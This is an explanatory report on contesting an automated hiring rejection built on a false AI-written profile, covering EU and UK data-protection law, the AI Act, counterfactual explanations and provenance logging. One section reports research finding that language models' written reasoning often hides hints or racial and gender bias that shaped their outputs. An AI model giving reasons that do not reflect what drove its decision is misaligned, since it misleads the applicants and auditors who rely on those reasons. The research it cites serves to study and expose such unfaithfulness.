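The words "actually applied" matter in CK's case because the agency's account did not match what had happened to her. The Court said she could use her right of access to obtain the profile the operator had actually relied on, and that the agency would have to explain how it arrived at that result. A company therefore can't answer with a tidied-up description of its usual method.

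How much an explanation helps Rosa depends largely on how specific it is. The employer could write that the system considered her education, skills and work history, and that her work history lowered her score. That answer would be clear and true, and a court might well accept it, but it would not reveal the false line. It would help her more to be told how far a change in her data would have altered the result, which is a form of explanation the Court suggested. Rosa would see at once what had gone wrong if the employer told her, "Without the dismissal for misconduct, you would have scored 61" (an invented figure). However, the Court said only that a national court could find this kind of explanation sufficient, and did not require it.

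### Trade secrets

Both companies had used trade secrecy to avoid giving details. Dun & Bradstreet Austria could also rely on a national statute that, as a rule, excluded access where it would compromise a business secret of the controller or a third party. The Court ruled that EU law does not permit such a general exclusion. A controller that believes the answer contains a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The outcome may be partial disclosure, but should not be a refusal to provide any information.

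A controller can no longer defeat a request for an explanation just by claiming secrecy, but the claim can still cause delay. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court's judgment, over a contract worth €120 a year. Most job applicants would give up long before that. The procedure also depends on the controller having the secret. An employer that buys scores from Vendor B may know nothing about how Vendor B calculates them, in which case it has nothing to hand over.

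### Whom Rosa can ask

Rosa should start with her employer, the only company she can name. The employer must tell her where it got her data, which should give her Vendor B's name. Vendor B must then disclose where it got the profile.

| Company | What it owes her if it is a controller | Would she see the false line? |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The score, the profile if it holds one, their source, and an explanation of the automatic rejection | If it holds the profile, or the explanation is specific enough |
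| Vendor B | The profile, its source and the score, and probably an explanation of the score | Yes |
| Vendor A | The profile, her data in the source text, and the names of recipients | Yes, next to the text that contradicts it |

If both vendors are processors, the employer must respond for all three companies and get the vendors' material from them. Rosa would then need to write one letter instead of three, provided the employer knows what its vendors hold. If the vendors are controllers and Rosa has to approach the three companies one after another, she could wait three months for replies, or nine if each company uses the two-month extension the GDPR allows for complex requests.

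The source text may also name the people whose misconduct Rosa reported. Vendor A could withhold their details, but under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* it could not use them as a reason to refuse everything.

A plain copy of the data would probably help Rosa more than an explanation. The Court distinguishes the two, basing the right to check that data are correct on the opening words of Article 15(1), not on the provision about "logic". Those opening words apply to any processing, so Rosa can get the sentence about her dismissal without proving that anyone made an automated decision. The Court said that Article 14 covers data that a controller generates itself, so Vendor A couldn't avoid Article 14 by arguing that its system wrote the profile instead of collecting it. It's also hard to see how a false sentence about her employment could be a trade secret.

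### Does SCHUFA reach a written profile?

The Court of Justice has not decided whether the reasoning in *SCHUFA* applies to a written profile. The ruling refers to a "probability value" that a credit information agency calculates about a person's ability to meet payment commitments.

The SCHUFA judgment needs only a modest extension to cover Vendor B's score. The employer rejects everyone who scores below 60, so the link between score and rejection is even closer than it was between SCHUFA's scores and the bank's refusals. Noguera expects the judgment to affect employment, along with health, insurance and housing. If Vendor B is a controller, Rosa has a good argument that it owes her an explanation of its own.

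It is harder to tell whether Vendor A's profile counts as a "decision" under Article 22. Rosa's lawyer could point out that the Court chose a broad meaning for the word so that companies could not avoid Article 22 by dividing the work among themselves. The false line in the profile also determined the outcome, since Rosa would have passed without it. Article 22 applies to automated processing in general, so it shouldn't matter that the output is a written sentence.

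Vendor A would reply that it only summarised documents, and that a summary does not evaluate anyone. It could add that a profile has no pass mark. The pattern of refusals showed that the bank relied on SCHUFA, but nobody can tell whether a profile will lead to a rejection without knowing what the downstream system does with it. In addition, the company that drew on the profile was Vendor B, which was not deciding whether to contract with Rosa. The employer was making that decision, and it drew on the score.

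Vendor A's argument is probably stronger for ordinary summaries. The Court was worried about a gap in protection, and that gap is smaller for a profile because Rosa can obtain the text through the general right of access. But she would not get an account of how Vendor A's system turned "reported misconduct" into "dismissed for misconduct". Rosa's case would be stronger if the profile ended with a recommendation such as "unsuitable for positions of trust" and Vendor B's system nearly always followed it.

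### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops or supplies an AI system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 86 is addressed to deployers. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Three conditions apply:

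- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act (except those for critical infrastructure).
- The decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, and assess creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. In insurance, it includes only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so someone whose home insurer used AI to refuse a claim could not rely on Article 86.

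Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when a decision isn't *solely* automated, which is its main advantage over the GDPR. If a recruiter considered the score of 54 and then turned Rosa down, Article 86 could still apply. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Rosa would use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR for the employer's fully automatic rejection. The AI Act otherwise leaves the GDPR unaffected, and Article 86 is best understood as covering decisions that Article 22 excludes because a human takes part.

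However, this right is rather weak for a chain of AI systems. Rosa can use it only against the employer, not either vendor. It also doesn't mention sources, so the employer could accurately describe the role of Vendor B's scoring system without referring to Vendor A.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the main duties of providers and deployers, including logging. The amendments do not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore applies from the Act's general start date, which remains 2 August 2026 in the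 consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

Article 86 formally applies already, but it covers only a "high-risk AI system". Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is among the rules that lawmakers postponed. Until December 2027, arguably no recruitment system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to.

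Rosa could argue that Annex III plainly lists systems for evaluating candidates, whatever the status of Article 6. She could add that, according to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the delay was due to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, and an employer needs neither of these to tell a rejected applicant what part a score played. However, Article 6 also removes some listed systems from the high-risk category, such as those that do only preparatory work and don't profile people, and it would be strange to apply the list without these exceptions.

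A transitional rule makes her position worse. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Every system in use today will have been on the market before that date. The rule also covers later copies of the same type and model, so an employer that bought an unchanged version of Vendor B's system in 2029 might still not have to give an explanation. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

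No court has ruled on these questions, but on the most likely reading, Article 86 gives Rosa no enforceable right before December 2027 and possibly none for some time after. How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. If replacing the underlying language model counts, the exemption may not last long, because vendors often replace their models.

### The proposal to change Article 22

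In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second package, the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR itself. At present, companies and regulators argue over whether an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract when a person could have made it. The Commission's text would have settled this in favour of companies by allowing such a decision to qualify. Rosa's employer would have found it much easier to justify the automatic cut-off. Rosa would probably have kept her right to an explanation, because the rejection would still have been an automated decision under Article 22.

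The member states seem to have resisted. The first compromise draft in the Council, which represents their governments, dates from February 2026 and appears to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the changes, welcomed the deletion. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favoured more reform, also predicted that the Council would deliver less than the Commission had proposed.

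The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. The Council will next negotiate with the Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. An early draft is only moderate evidence of what the final text will say, and the Commission's wording could return. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions adopt a text.

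The package may also affect Rosa through its proposed changes to Article 12, which governs how companies must handle requests. The campaign group Liberties warns that these changes would make it harder for people to access their data. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. If that became law, an employer might argue that Rosa was really collecting evidence for a claim. She could reply with some force that she wanted to find and correct a false statement about herself.

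### The UK's rules

The UK has relaxed its rules further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Companies no longer need a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to make a significant automated decision. Most can rely on their legitimate interests, as they do for much other processing. The tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or trade union membership, but Rosa's profile contains no such data.

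In exchange, the company must give the person information about the decision, let her make representations, and enable her to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Rosa's employer would therefore have to tell her about the automated rejection without waiting for her to ask, which is similar to Colorado's approach. But the new articles do not say that the information must include reasons. To get reasons, she would still rely on the UK version of Article 15, which keeps the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision.

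A decision counts as solely automated in the UK if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, the company must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. A decision is probably still solely automated if a recruiter merely confirms every score below 60. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could change without a new Act of Parliament.

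Neither EU judgment binds British courts, because both came after the UK's transition out of EU law finished at the end of 2020, but judges may take them into account. A British court could fairly easily find *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* persuasive, since it interprets words that are still in the UK's Article 15. *SCHUFA* is less certain to persuade, because it interprets an article that the UK has replaced. The new wording refers to human involvement "in the taking of the decision", which seems to direct attention to the employer and away from the vendors.

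Rosa can still ask each controller in the UK for a copy of her data, but under the 2025 Act a company only has to make a "reasonable and proportionate" search. An employer that keeps the profile in her application file should find it in such a search. But if the profile went straight from Vendor A's system to Vendor B's and nobody attached it to her application, the employer may argue that it searched everywhere it reasonably could and found only a score.

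## Whether explanations help people contest decisions

An explanation can meet every legal requirement and still be useless to Rosa, because people want explanations for different purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what to do differently next time. Companies, however, want explanations to justify what they did.

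These purposes require different information. To find an error, Rosa needs the particular facts behind the decision. Advice about what to change assumes those facts are correct. A justification gives the employer's rule and the reasons for it, and it can be sound even when the facts are wrong. For example, because its staff handle cash, an employer might turn away people who were dismissed for misconduct, and Rosa might well agree with that policy.

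The UK's data protection regulator distinguishes six types of explanation in ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*. Most people probably have in mind what it calls a rationale explanation, which gives the reasons for a decision in plain language. Rosa would get more from a "data explanation", which covers the data used in her particular case and how the system used them. A "responsibility explanation" would help too, since it includes whom to contact for a human review. (The other three cover fairness, safety and performance, and impact.)

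### Three explanations of one rejection

Suppose the employer sends Rosa one of the following. The wording and figures are invented.

| Kind of explanation | What Rosa receives | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| List of factors | "The main factors were your employment record and your qualifications." | Guess |
| Counterfactual | "Without the dismissal for misconduct, you would have scored 61." | Spot the error and deny it |
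| Decisive sentence with its source | The sentence about her dismissal, beside the passage recording that she had reported misconduct | Show the error to anyone who can read both |

Only the sentence with its source lets her show the error. With the counterfactual, she would know what to deny. But unless she had a letter from her old employer that settled the matter, a recruiter would have only her word against a vendor's profile, and some people who were dismissed for misconduct also deny it. The list of factors is accurate and looks complete, so she would probably conclude that she had too little experience and not contest the decision.

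Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that contesting a decision requires transparency about both the system and the rationale for the decision. That isn't enough for Rosa, because the employer applied its rationale to evidence that contained a mistake.

Access to data helps only people who can interpret the data and act on them, as Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) warn in *The Right to Explanation*. Most people couldn't use a table of model weights. But the false line in Rosa's profile is an ordinary sentence about her own life, and nobody is better placed to check it. She may need help finding it if the profile is long or the vendor holds a lot of other data about her.

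### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell designed counterfactual explanations partly for this problem. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Write *x* for Rosa's profile, *f*(*x*) for its score and *y*′ for the score she needed. The method searches for an altered profile *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

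λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first part is large if the altered profile misses the target score, and the second is large if the profile differs a lot from the real one. Raising the weight λ forces the search to hit the target, and minimising the distance *d* then selects the closest profile that does. None of this requires Rosa to understand how the model works or the vendor to disclose it.

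The best argument for the method is that it helps people find errors in their data. European law lets people correct inaccurate data, but Wachter and her co-authors read it as not requiring companies to specify which data influenced a decision. Someone might therefore have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual identifies one that mattered. If a lender explains that a higher income would have secured the loan, the applicant can check whether the lender had her income right. The paper recommends giving such explanations on request for any decision, whether or not a human took part. It also notes that, because models change, a company must either compute the counterfactuals at the time of the decision or keep a copy of the model.

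Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions behind this kind of explanation:

- *Changing a feature corresponds to an action.* A borrower who needs $5,000 more income might change jobs, but that resets his length of employment, which the model also counts, and the lender may refuse him again.
- *Statistics from the training data can put different features on one scale.* The distance *d* has to compare dollars with years, and the spread of values among past applicants doesn't show which change is easier for a given person.
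- *Only this decision matters.* The recommended change may have costs elsewhere in the person's life.
- *The model is stable, monotonic and binary.* "Monotonic" means that moving a feature further in the favourable direction never hurts, and "binary" that the only outcomes are yes and no.

The assumption about scale is even harder to defend for text. Replacing "reported" with "was dismissed for" changes only a few words but completely changes the meaning, so whoever defines *d* decides whether the two profiles are close.

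But most of these objections are about advice for the future. Rosa wants to know which sentence got her application rejected, and the answer will still be true of the old model even if Vendor B replaces it next month. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* defends the method on the same ground.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that several different changes would usually have been enough, and that the company chooses which of them to disclose. This is a bigger problem for Rosa. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a type of sufficient reason. Suppose that removing the dismissal would bring Rosa's score to 61, that adding a professional certificate would bring it to 60, and that either is sufficient. Researchers have worked on "actionable" explanations,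 which avoid telling people to make impossible changes, and Rosa can't undo a past dismissal. A system designed to give such explanations would therefore leave out the false dismissal and recommend the certificate. She would pay for the course and perhaps get the next job, but the dismissal would stay in her profile.

The principal reasons that US lenders must give are vaguer than counterfactuals, but they should include whatever counted most heavily against the applicant, even if she can do nothing about it. Wachter and her co-authors suggest that a company could also offer many counterfactuals instead of one. Barocas and colleagues point out that a large enough set starts to reveal the model, and companies that want to protect it will resist.

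### When a language model writes the reasons

If Vendor B's system is a language model, it can return a paragraph of reasons along with the score of 54. This adds almost nothing to the vendor's costs, and the paragraph is likely to be more specific than a list of factors. But the paragraph is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that produced the score. Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* if it matches what caused the output.

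In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

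Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks studied a situation closer to Rosa's in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked models whether to interview job candidates, and varied the signs of race and gender in otherwise identical applications. Once the prompts included realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

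Other tests have had more favourable results. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used prompts without hints. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and measured how often a model systematically gave the same answer to both and argued plausibly for each. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model had looked unreliable on a different test. The evaluation group METR offered a partial explanation later that year. When a clue was too complicated to use without written working, the models it tested nearly always showed the working.

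A dismissal for misconduct is a simple clue, and a model can mark someone down for it without writing anything out, so METR's result gives Rosa little reassurance. But a model may be more likely to mention a dismissal, which is an acceptable reason to reject someone, than the hints or signs of race, which the models were not supposed to rely on. None of these experiments tested that. They also used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what a vendor runs today.

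If the stated reason is unfaithful, Rosa may waste her one chance to object. If she is told that she lacks experience with customers, she could send proof that she has plenty, and her new score might still fall below 60. A faithful reason would be "dismissed for misconduct". That claim about Rosa is false, but she needs to see it to know what to contest.

Asking the model for reasons after a complaint is probably worse than having it write them at the time of the decision. A new run would receive the profile and the score of 54 and write a justification for that score, and it could presumably do the same for a score of 45.

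### What people do with explanations

User studies have mostly measured how explanations affect understanding and attitudes. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne had 127 volunteers predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Counterfactual explanations led to more accurate predictions than descriptions that explained nothing, but no more accurate than ordinary causal explanations ("because X"). Participants nevertheless found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. Someone satisfied with an explanation may see less reason to contest the decision.

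In *Explaining Models* (2019), Jonathan Dodge and colleagues showed more than 160 online workers explanations of a model that predicted reoffending. Some styles of explanation were better at exposing unfairness that ran through the whole model, while others were better at exposing unfairness in particular cases. A company that uses one standard format will therefore probably hide some kinds of error.

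Mireia Yurrita and colleagues studied the separate effects of explanations and the opportunity to contest in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), where 267 participants judged a loan decision. Explanations made participants rate the information they had received as fairer, and a way to contest the decision made them rate the procedure as fairer, so neither seems to be a substitute for the other.

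All three studies used scenarios or other people's cases. No participant had just lost a job because of a false statement about themselves, so the results are little evidence of how many people in Rosa's position would notice the error or act on it.

### The moral case for a right to explanation

Philosophers have asked whether companies owe people explanations at all. Vredenburgh (2022), in an article also called *The Right to Explanation*, says they often do, because people need to be able to speak up for their own interests in institutions they can't avoid. She calls this "informed self-advocacy", which includes having some influence on the rules, planning one's life around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. In her view, an interest justifies a right if the interest is important and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives do, and the burden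 is tolerable.

Vredenburgh argues that people need to know the rule behind a decision and the reasons for that rule, and should have free experts to help them use this information. To the objection that people need evidence of wrongdoing and that explanations are an expensive extra, Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for a number of low-skilled jobs that required a personality test, and was rejected for all of them. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father filed a discrimination complaint. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and his father was a retired lawyer, but most applicants who heard that they were "red" would not have known what to make of it.

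To keep the cost down, she asks only for a general description of the rules. Her example is an Australian welfare system that wrongly treated annual income as if it were earned evenly across the year, and so sent false debt notices to people with irregular work. Once the method was public, recipients could correct their debts without knowing how the system had handled their own cases. A general description was enough because the mistake was in the rule. In Rosa's case, the rule may be reasonable and the mistake is in a fact about her, so a general description would not reveal it.

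Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that most versions of a right to an explanation are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to secure what their supporters want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

Rosa's case might look like one of the exceptions. How rare such cases are is an empirical question, and chains of AI systems may well make them more common. But Karlan and Kugelberg could reply, it seems rightly, that a right to a copy of her data would expose such a factual error without any explanation. This reply is less convincing when the data are accurate but the system drew an absurd conclusion from them, because the person then has no data to correct and can only challenge the reasoning.

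Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) challenge Vredenburgh's argument more directly. An explanation that helps people defend themselves has to be true and independently checkable. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover what matters along the way. A general right to explanation would therefore make decisions worse, they argue, so where people are owed a full explanation, it must be for other reasons, such as legality, fairness or trust. Hiring is often open-ended in this sense, but showing Rosa one sentence and its source would not restrict how Vendor B's system weighs anything, and she could check the sentence in a minute.

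Others hold that an accurate system needs no explanation, because what people care about is getting the right result. This argument is strongest in medicine, where a missed diagnosis is worse than an unexplained one. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, replies that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the final decision once people are involved. In one experiment he cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. This weakens the argument from accuracy, though it doesn't show that explanations would have kept the recruiters alert.

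Buijsman proposes that a human should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. That would rule out the employer's automatic cut-off, but it might not help Rosa, since a recruiter who had read her profile could sincerely explain that the company doesn't hire people dismissed for misconduct.

### A right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside regulation of whole systems. Scholars had written much more about the GDPR's supposed right to explanation than about its right to contest. In their view, being informed matters mainly because it allows people to challenge decisions.

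Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui's *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises how Kaminski and Urban classify such rights. A law can spell out the procedure, with deadlines and required forms, or declare only that people may contest a decision and leave the details to others. It can also specify grounds on which the person should win, or provide only a process. Rosa would do best with both a detailed procedure and a specified ground, for example a rule that the employer must reconsider within 30 days if a statement in her profile contradicts its source. If she had only a right to "contest", the employer could read her letter, look at the profile again and confirm the rejection.

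The argument still leaves a need for explanations. Kaminski and Urban would include notice and an explanation in any workable procedure. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) argues that a challenge is arbitrary without an explanation, and that an explanation is "passive information" if people have no means of challenging the decision.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five ways a challenge can fail: the person gets no reasons, gets reasons but no evidence, has evidence but nowhere to submit it, faces a reviewer with no clear standards, or wins but gets no remedy. Laws on explanation deal with the missing reasons. Rosa's list of factors gives her reasons but no evidence.

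Stewart also coded 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had been resolved.

| Access to evidence | Resolved cases | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Partial | 58 | 56 (97%) |
| Full | 51 | 45 (88%) |

All six claims that failed with full access were against online platforms, which the US statute Section 230 shields from much liability. Explanations that gave a score without the threshold or the factors did about as well as no explanation.

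These percentages greatly overstate what access to evidence would do for an ordinary applicant, so they are less useful than the five kinds of failure. Strong cases are more likely to reach court and to obtain documents, as Stewart acknowledges. He also did all the coding himself. In borderline cases, he counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so some cases may have landed in that group because they were already strong.

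Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation", which would in effect let the affected person choose what to change and have the decision run again. The company would no longer choose the counterfactual, so Rosa could ask for her score without the dismissal instead of hearing about a certificate. But she would first have to know that the dismissal was in her profile. The result would also show only that the line had affected her score, so she would still need the source text to prove it false. Vendor B could run the test properly only if someone had kept the exact profile its system read and the version of the model that scored it.

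## Logging what each AI system read and wrote

Nobody can rerun Rosa's case, or even look up what happened in it, unless the companies kept records at the time. Software companies keep logs mostly so that engineers can find faults. An engineer may need only the time of a request and an error code, but Rosa needs the text that each system read and the text it wrote.

### What to record

Each company in a chain should keep at least the following every time its system handles a person's case:

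| Item | Why a later challenge needs it |
|---|---|
| The person concerned | Without an identifier, a vendor can't find Rosa's case among thousands |
| Input documents | They show that she reported misconduct |
| Retrieved text, as it stood at the time | A web page or database entry may have changed since |
| The full prompt | An instruction such as "list any disciplinary problems" may have invited the error |
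| Model version and settings | A rerun on another version tests a different system |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | A search under the wrong name could bring in someone else's dismissal |
| The exact output | The vendor may have changed its stored copy since |
| Human edits | An employee, not the model, may have written the false line |
| The time of each step | A correction may have arrived before the decision or after it |

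A tool call is a request from an AI system to other software, for example to search a database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the question of who had the authority to make a call from the question of where the information behind it came from. Many security logs mainly record authority. In Rosa's case the fault is entirely in the information, so these logs would show no problem. Vendor A's system had permission to open her file, and Vendor B's had permission to score her.

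### The W3C PROV model

Saved texts alone don't show which one led to which. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for recording these links. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's three basic categories. An *entity* is a piece of data, such as a document or a score. An *activity* is a process that uses or produces data. An *agent* is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, which can be a person or a piece of software, so the term covers much more than AI agents.

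Fixed relations connect them. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *was generated by* an activity. One entity *was derived from* another if it is based on it. An activity *was associated with* the agent responsible for it. Rosa's case looks like this (the times are invented):

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the profile (09:14) | used | Source text |
| Writing the profile | was associated with | Vendor A's system |
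| Profile | was generated by | Writing the profile |
| Profile | was derived from | Source text |
| Scoring (09:16) | used | Profile |
| Scoring | was associated with | Vendor B's system |
| Score of 54 | was generated by | Scoring |
| Applying the cut-off (09:17) | used | Score of 54 |
| Applying the cut-off | was associated with | Employer's system |
| Rejection | was generated by | Applying the cut-off |

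An investigator can start from the rejection and work back through the score and the profile to the source text. She can also work forwards from the profile to find any other scores based on it. No single company would hold all ten lines, and joining them is a separate problem.

No line connects the scoring with the source text. If the record is complete, Vendor B's system never read the document that would have cleared Rosa. But if Vendor B doesn't log everything its system reads, the system may have read the document anyway.

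The record is good evidence of what each system read, but it doesn't establish what caused the score. "Used" means only that the profile went into the scoring system. If the profile contained forty statements, all forty went in, and a missing qualification might still account for the 54. A replay or some other test is needed to find out whether it does. Similarly, "was derived from" doesn't mean that the profile matches the source text, since this profile was derived from the text and contradicts it.

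Vendor A could keep a more detailed record by treating each sentence of the profile as a separate entity and linking it to its source passage. The false line would then appear next to the words that refute it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a large library of skills for AI agents that maps each claim it retains to a source, so records this detailed are probably feasible.

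### Recording the links or reconstructing them

PROV predates today's language models and has no category for a prompt or a model's reply. Souza and colleagues added these in PROV-AGENT, which treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent and each tool run or language model call as an activity. The model call *used* a prompt and a particular model, with details such as the model's provider and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). It generated a response, and the tool run *was informed by* the model call. Plain PROV would show that the scoring used Rosa's profile, and PROV-AGENT would also preserve the prompt containing the profile and the model's reply.

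The software captures all this while the system runs. A developer adds one line of code above each function the agent can call, and sends requests to the language model through a wrapper that copies the prompt, the response and the model's details into a database. The first implementation doesn't record which version of each tool was running, although the design allows for it and an exact replay might need it.

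Souza and colleagues tried PROV-AGENT on a workflow that imitates the 3D printing of metal parts. For each layer, sensors collect data on the part, a physics model simulates ways to continue, another program scores the options, and GPT-4o chooses one. The choice feeds into the next layer, so an early mistake can spread through thousands of layers. The researchers described five kinds of question users could answer from the record, including which prompt and response led to a surprising choice, where bad data originated, and which later results it affected.

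They gave no error rates and no comparison with other tools, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still unfinished. The test shows that the record can hold the answers, but not how reliably it does. Someone also has to notice that a choice is surprising before looking it up. One of the five questions is about the reasoning behind a decision, and the answer is taken from the model's response. As Chen and colleagues found with their hints, that response may not mention what actually influenced the model.

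PROV-AGENT is no use if nobody installed it before the decision. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, take the opposite approach and reconstruct the links afterwards from ordinary logs, in three steps:

1. AgentTrails collects identifying strings, such as file names and storage numbers, from the result of each tool call. Write *K*(*e*) for the strings that identify a piece of data *e*, and refs(*c*) for the strings that a later call *c* refers to. If the two sets overlap, that is, if *K*(*e*) ∩ refs(*c*) ≠ ∅, the system links *e* to *c*.
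2. It looks for weaker evidence, such as shared values or search terms, and stores these matches as candidates.
3. A language model proposes changes to the resulting graph. The system accepts only those that refer to real items, keep events in order of time and fit the graph's format.

A user can still see which links came from which step, which would matter a good deal in a dispute. If one call saved "profile_8812" and a later call opened "profile_8812", a court could reasonably rely on the link. A link made because two texts both contain the word "misconduct" is closer to a guess.

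Wu and colleagues demonstrated AgentTrails on a physics problem and a set of gene analyses. In the physics problem, the graph showed how several constants fed into one intermediate result, which the agent then used in two further calculations. This structure was hard to see in the original log. In the gene analyses, the best-scoring run took a direct route, while lower-scoring runs made detours. Neither demonstration measures how often the links are correct. To measure this, they marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs, but they describe the results only as "promising" and give no figures.

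PROV-AGENT's approach is better for a company building a new system, because recording a link is safer than inferring it. AgentTrails suits an auditor who arrives later and must rely on existing records. Neither can recover information that nobody saved. If Vendor A logged only "profile created, 09:14", no later analysis will show which documents its system read. Both teams also worked with scientific tasks, where nobody had a reason to hide anything.

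### A log that looks complete

Suppose an auditor asks Vendor A how its system wrote Rosa's profile and receives this (invented) log:

| Time | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:03 | Documents retrieved for applicant 8812 | OK |
| 09:14:05 | Language model called | OK |
| 09:14:11 | Language model called | OK |
| 09:14:15 | Profile sent to client | OK |

Nian and colleagues propose five criteria that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. This log lists every action in order, with a time, but meets none of the criteria.

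| Criterion | The auditor's question | Why the log fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It omits what went in and what came out |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It doesn't explain the second model call |
| Policy checkability | Did the system follow the rules? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It identifies no model, client or employee |
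| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Vendor A's staff can edit it without leaving a trace |

The paper measures action recoverability by how many of the relevant actions appear in the log and how much of each one an auditor can reconstruct. Suppose the auditor needs four facts about the retrieval (the applicant, the documents, their text and the time), five about each of the two model calls (the prompt, model version, settings, output and time) and three about the delivery (the recipient, the text and the time). The log contains two of the four, one of the five for each call, and one of the three. All the actions appear in the log, but the average fraction of each that the auditor can reconstruct is only (2/4 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/3) ÷ 4, or about 31%.

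*Lifecycle coverage* is about the stages of a run, including retries and approvals. Suppose an automatic check found the model's first draft too long, so the model ran again, and the shorter second draft changed "reported misconduct" to "dismissed for misconduct". An auditor who knew this would look at the length limit straight away, but she can't tell from this log whether the second call was a retry or dealt with another document.

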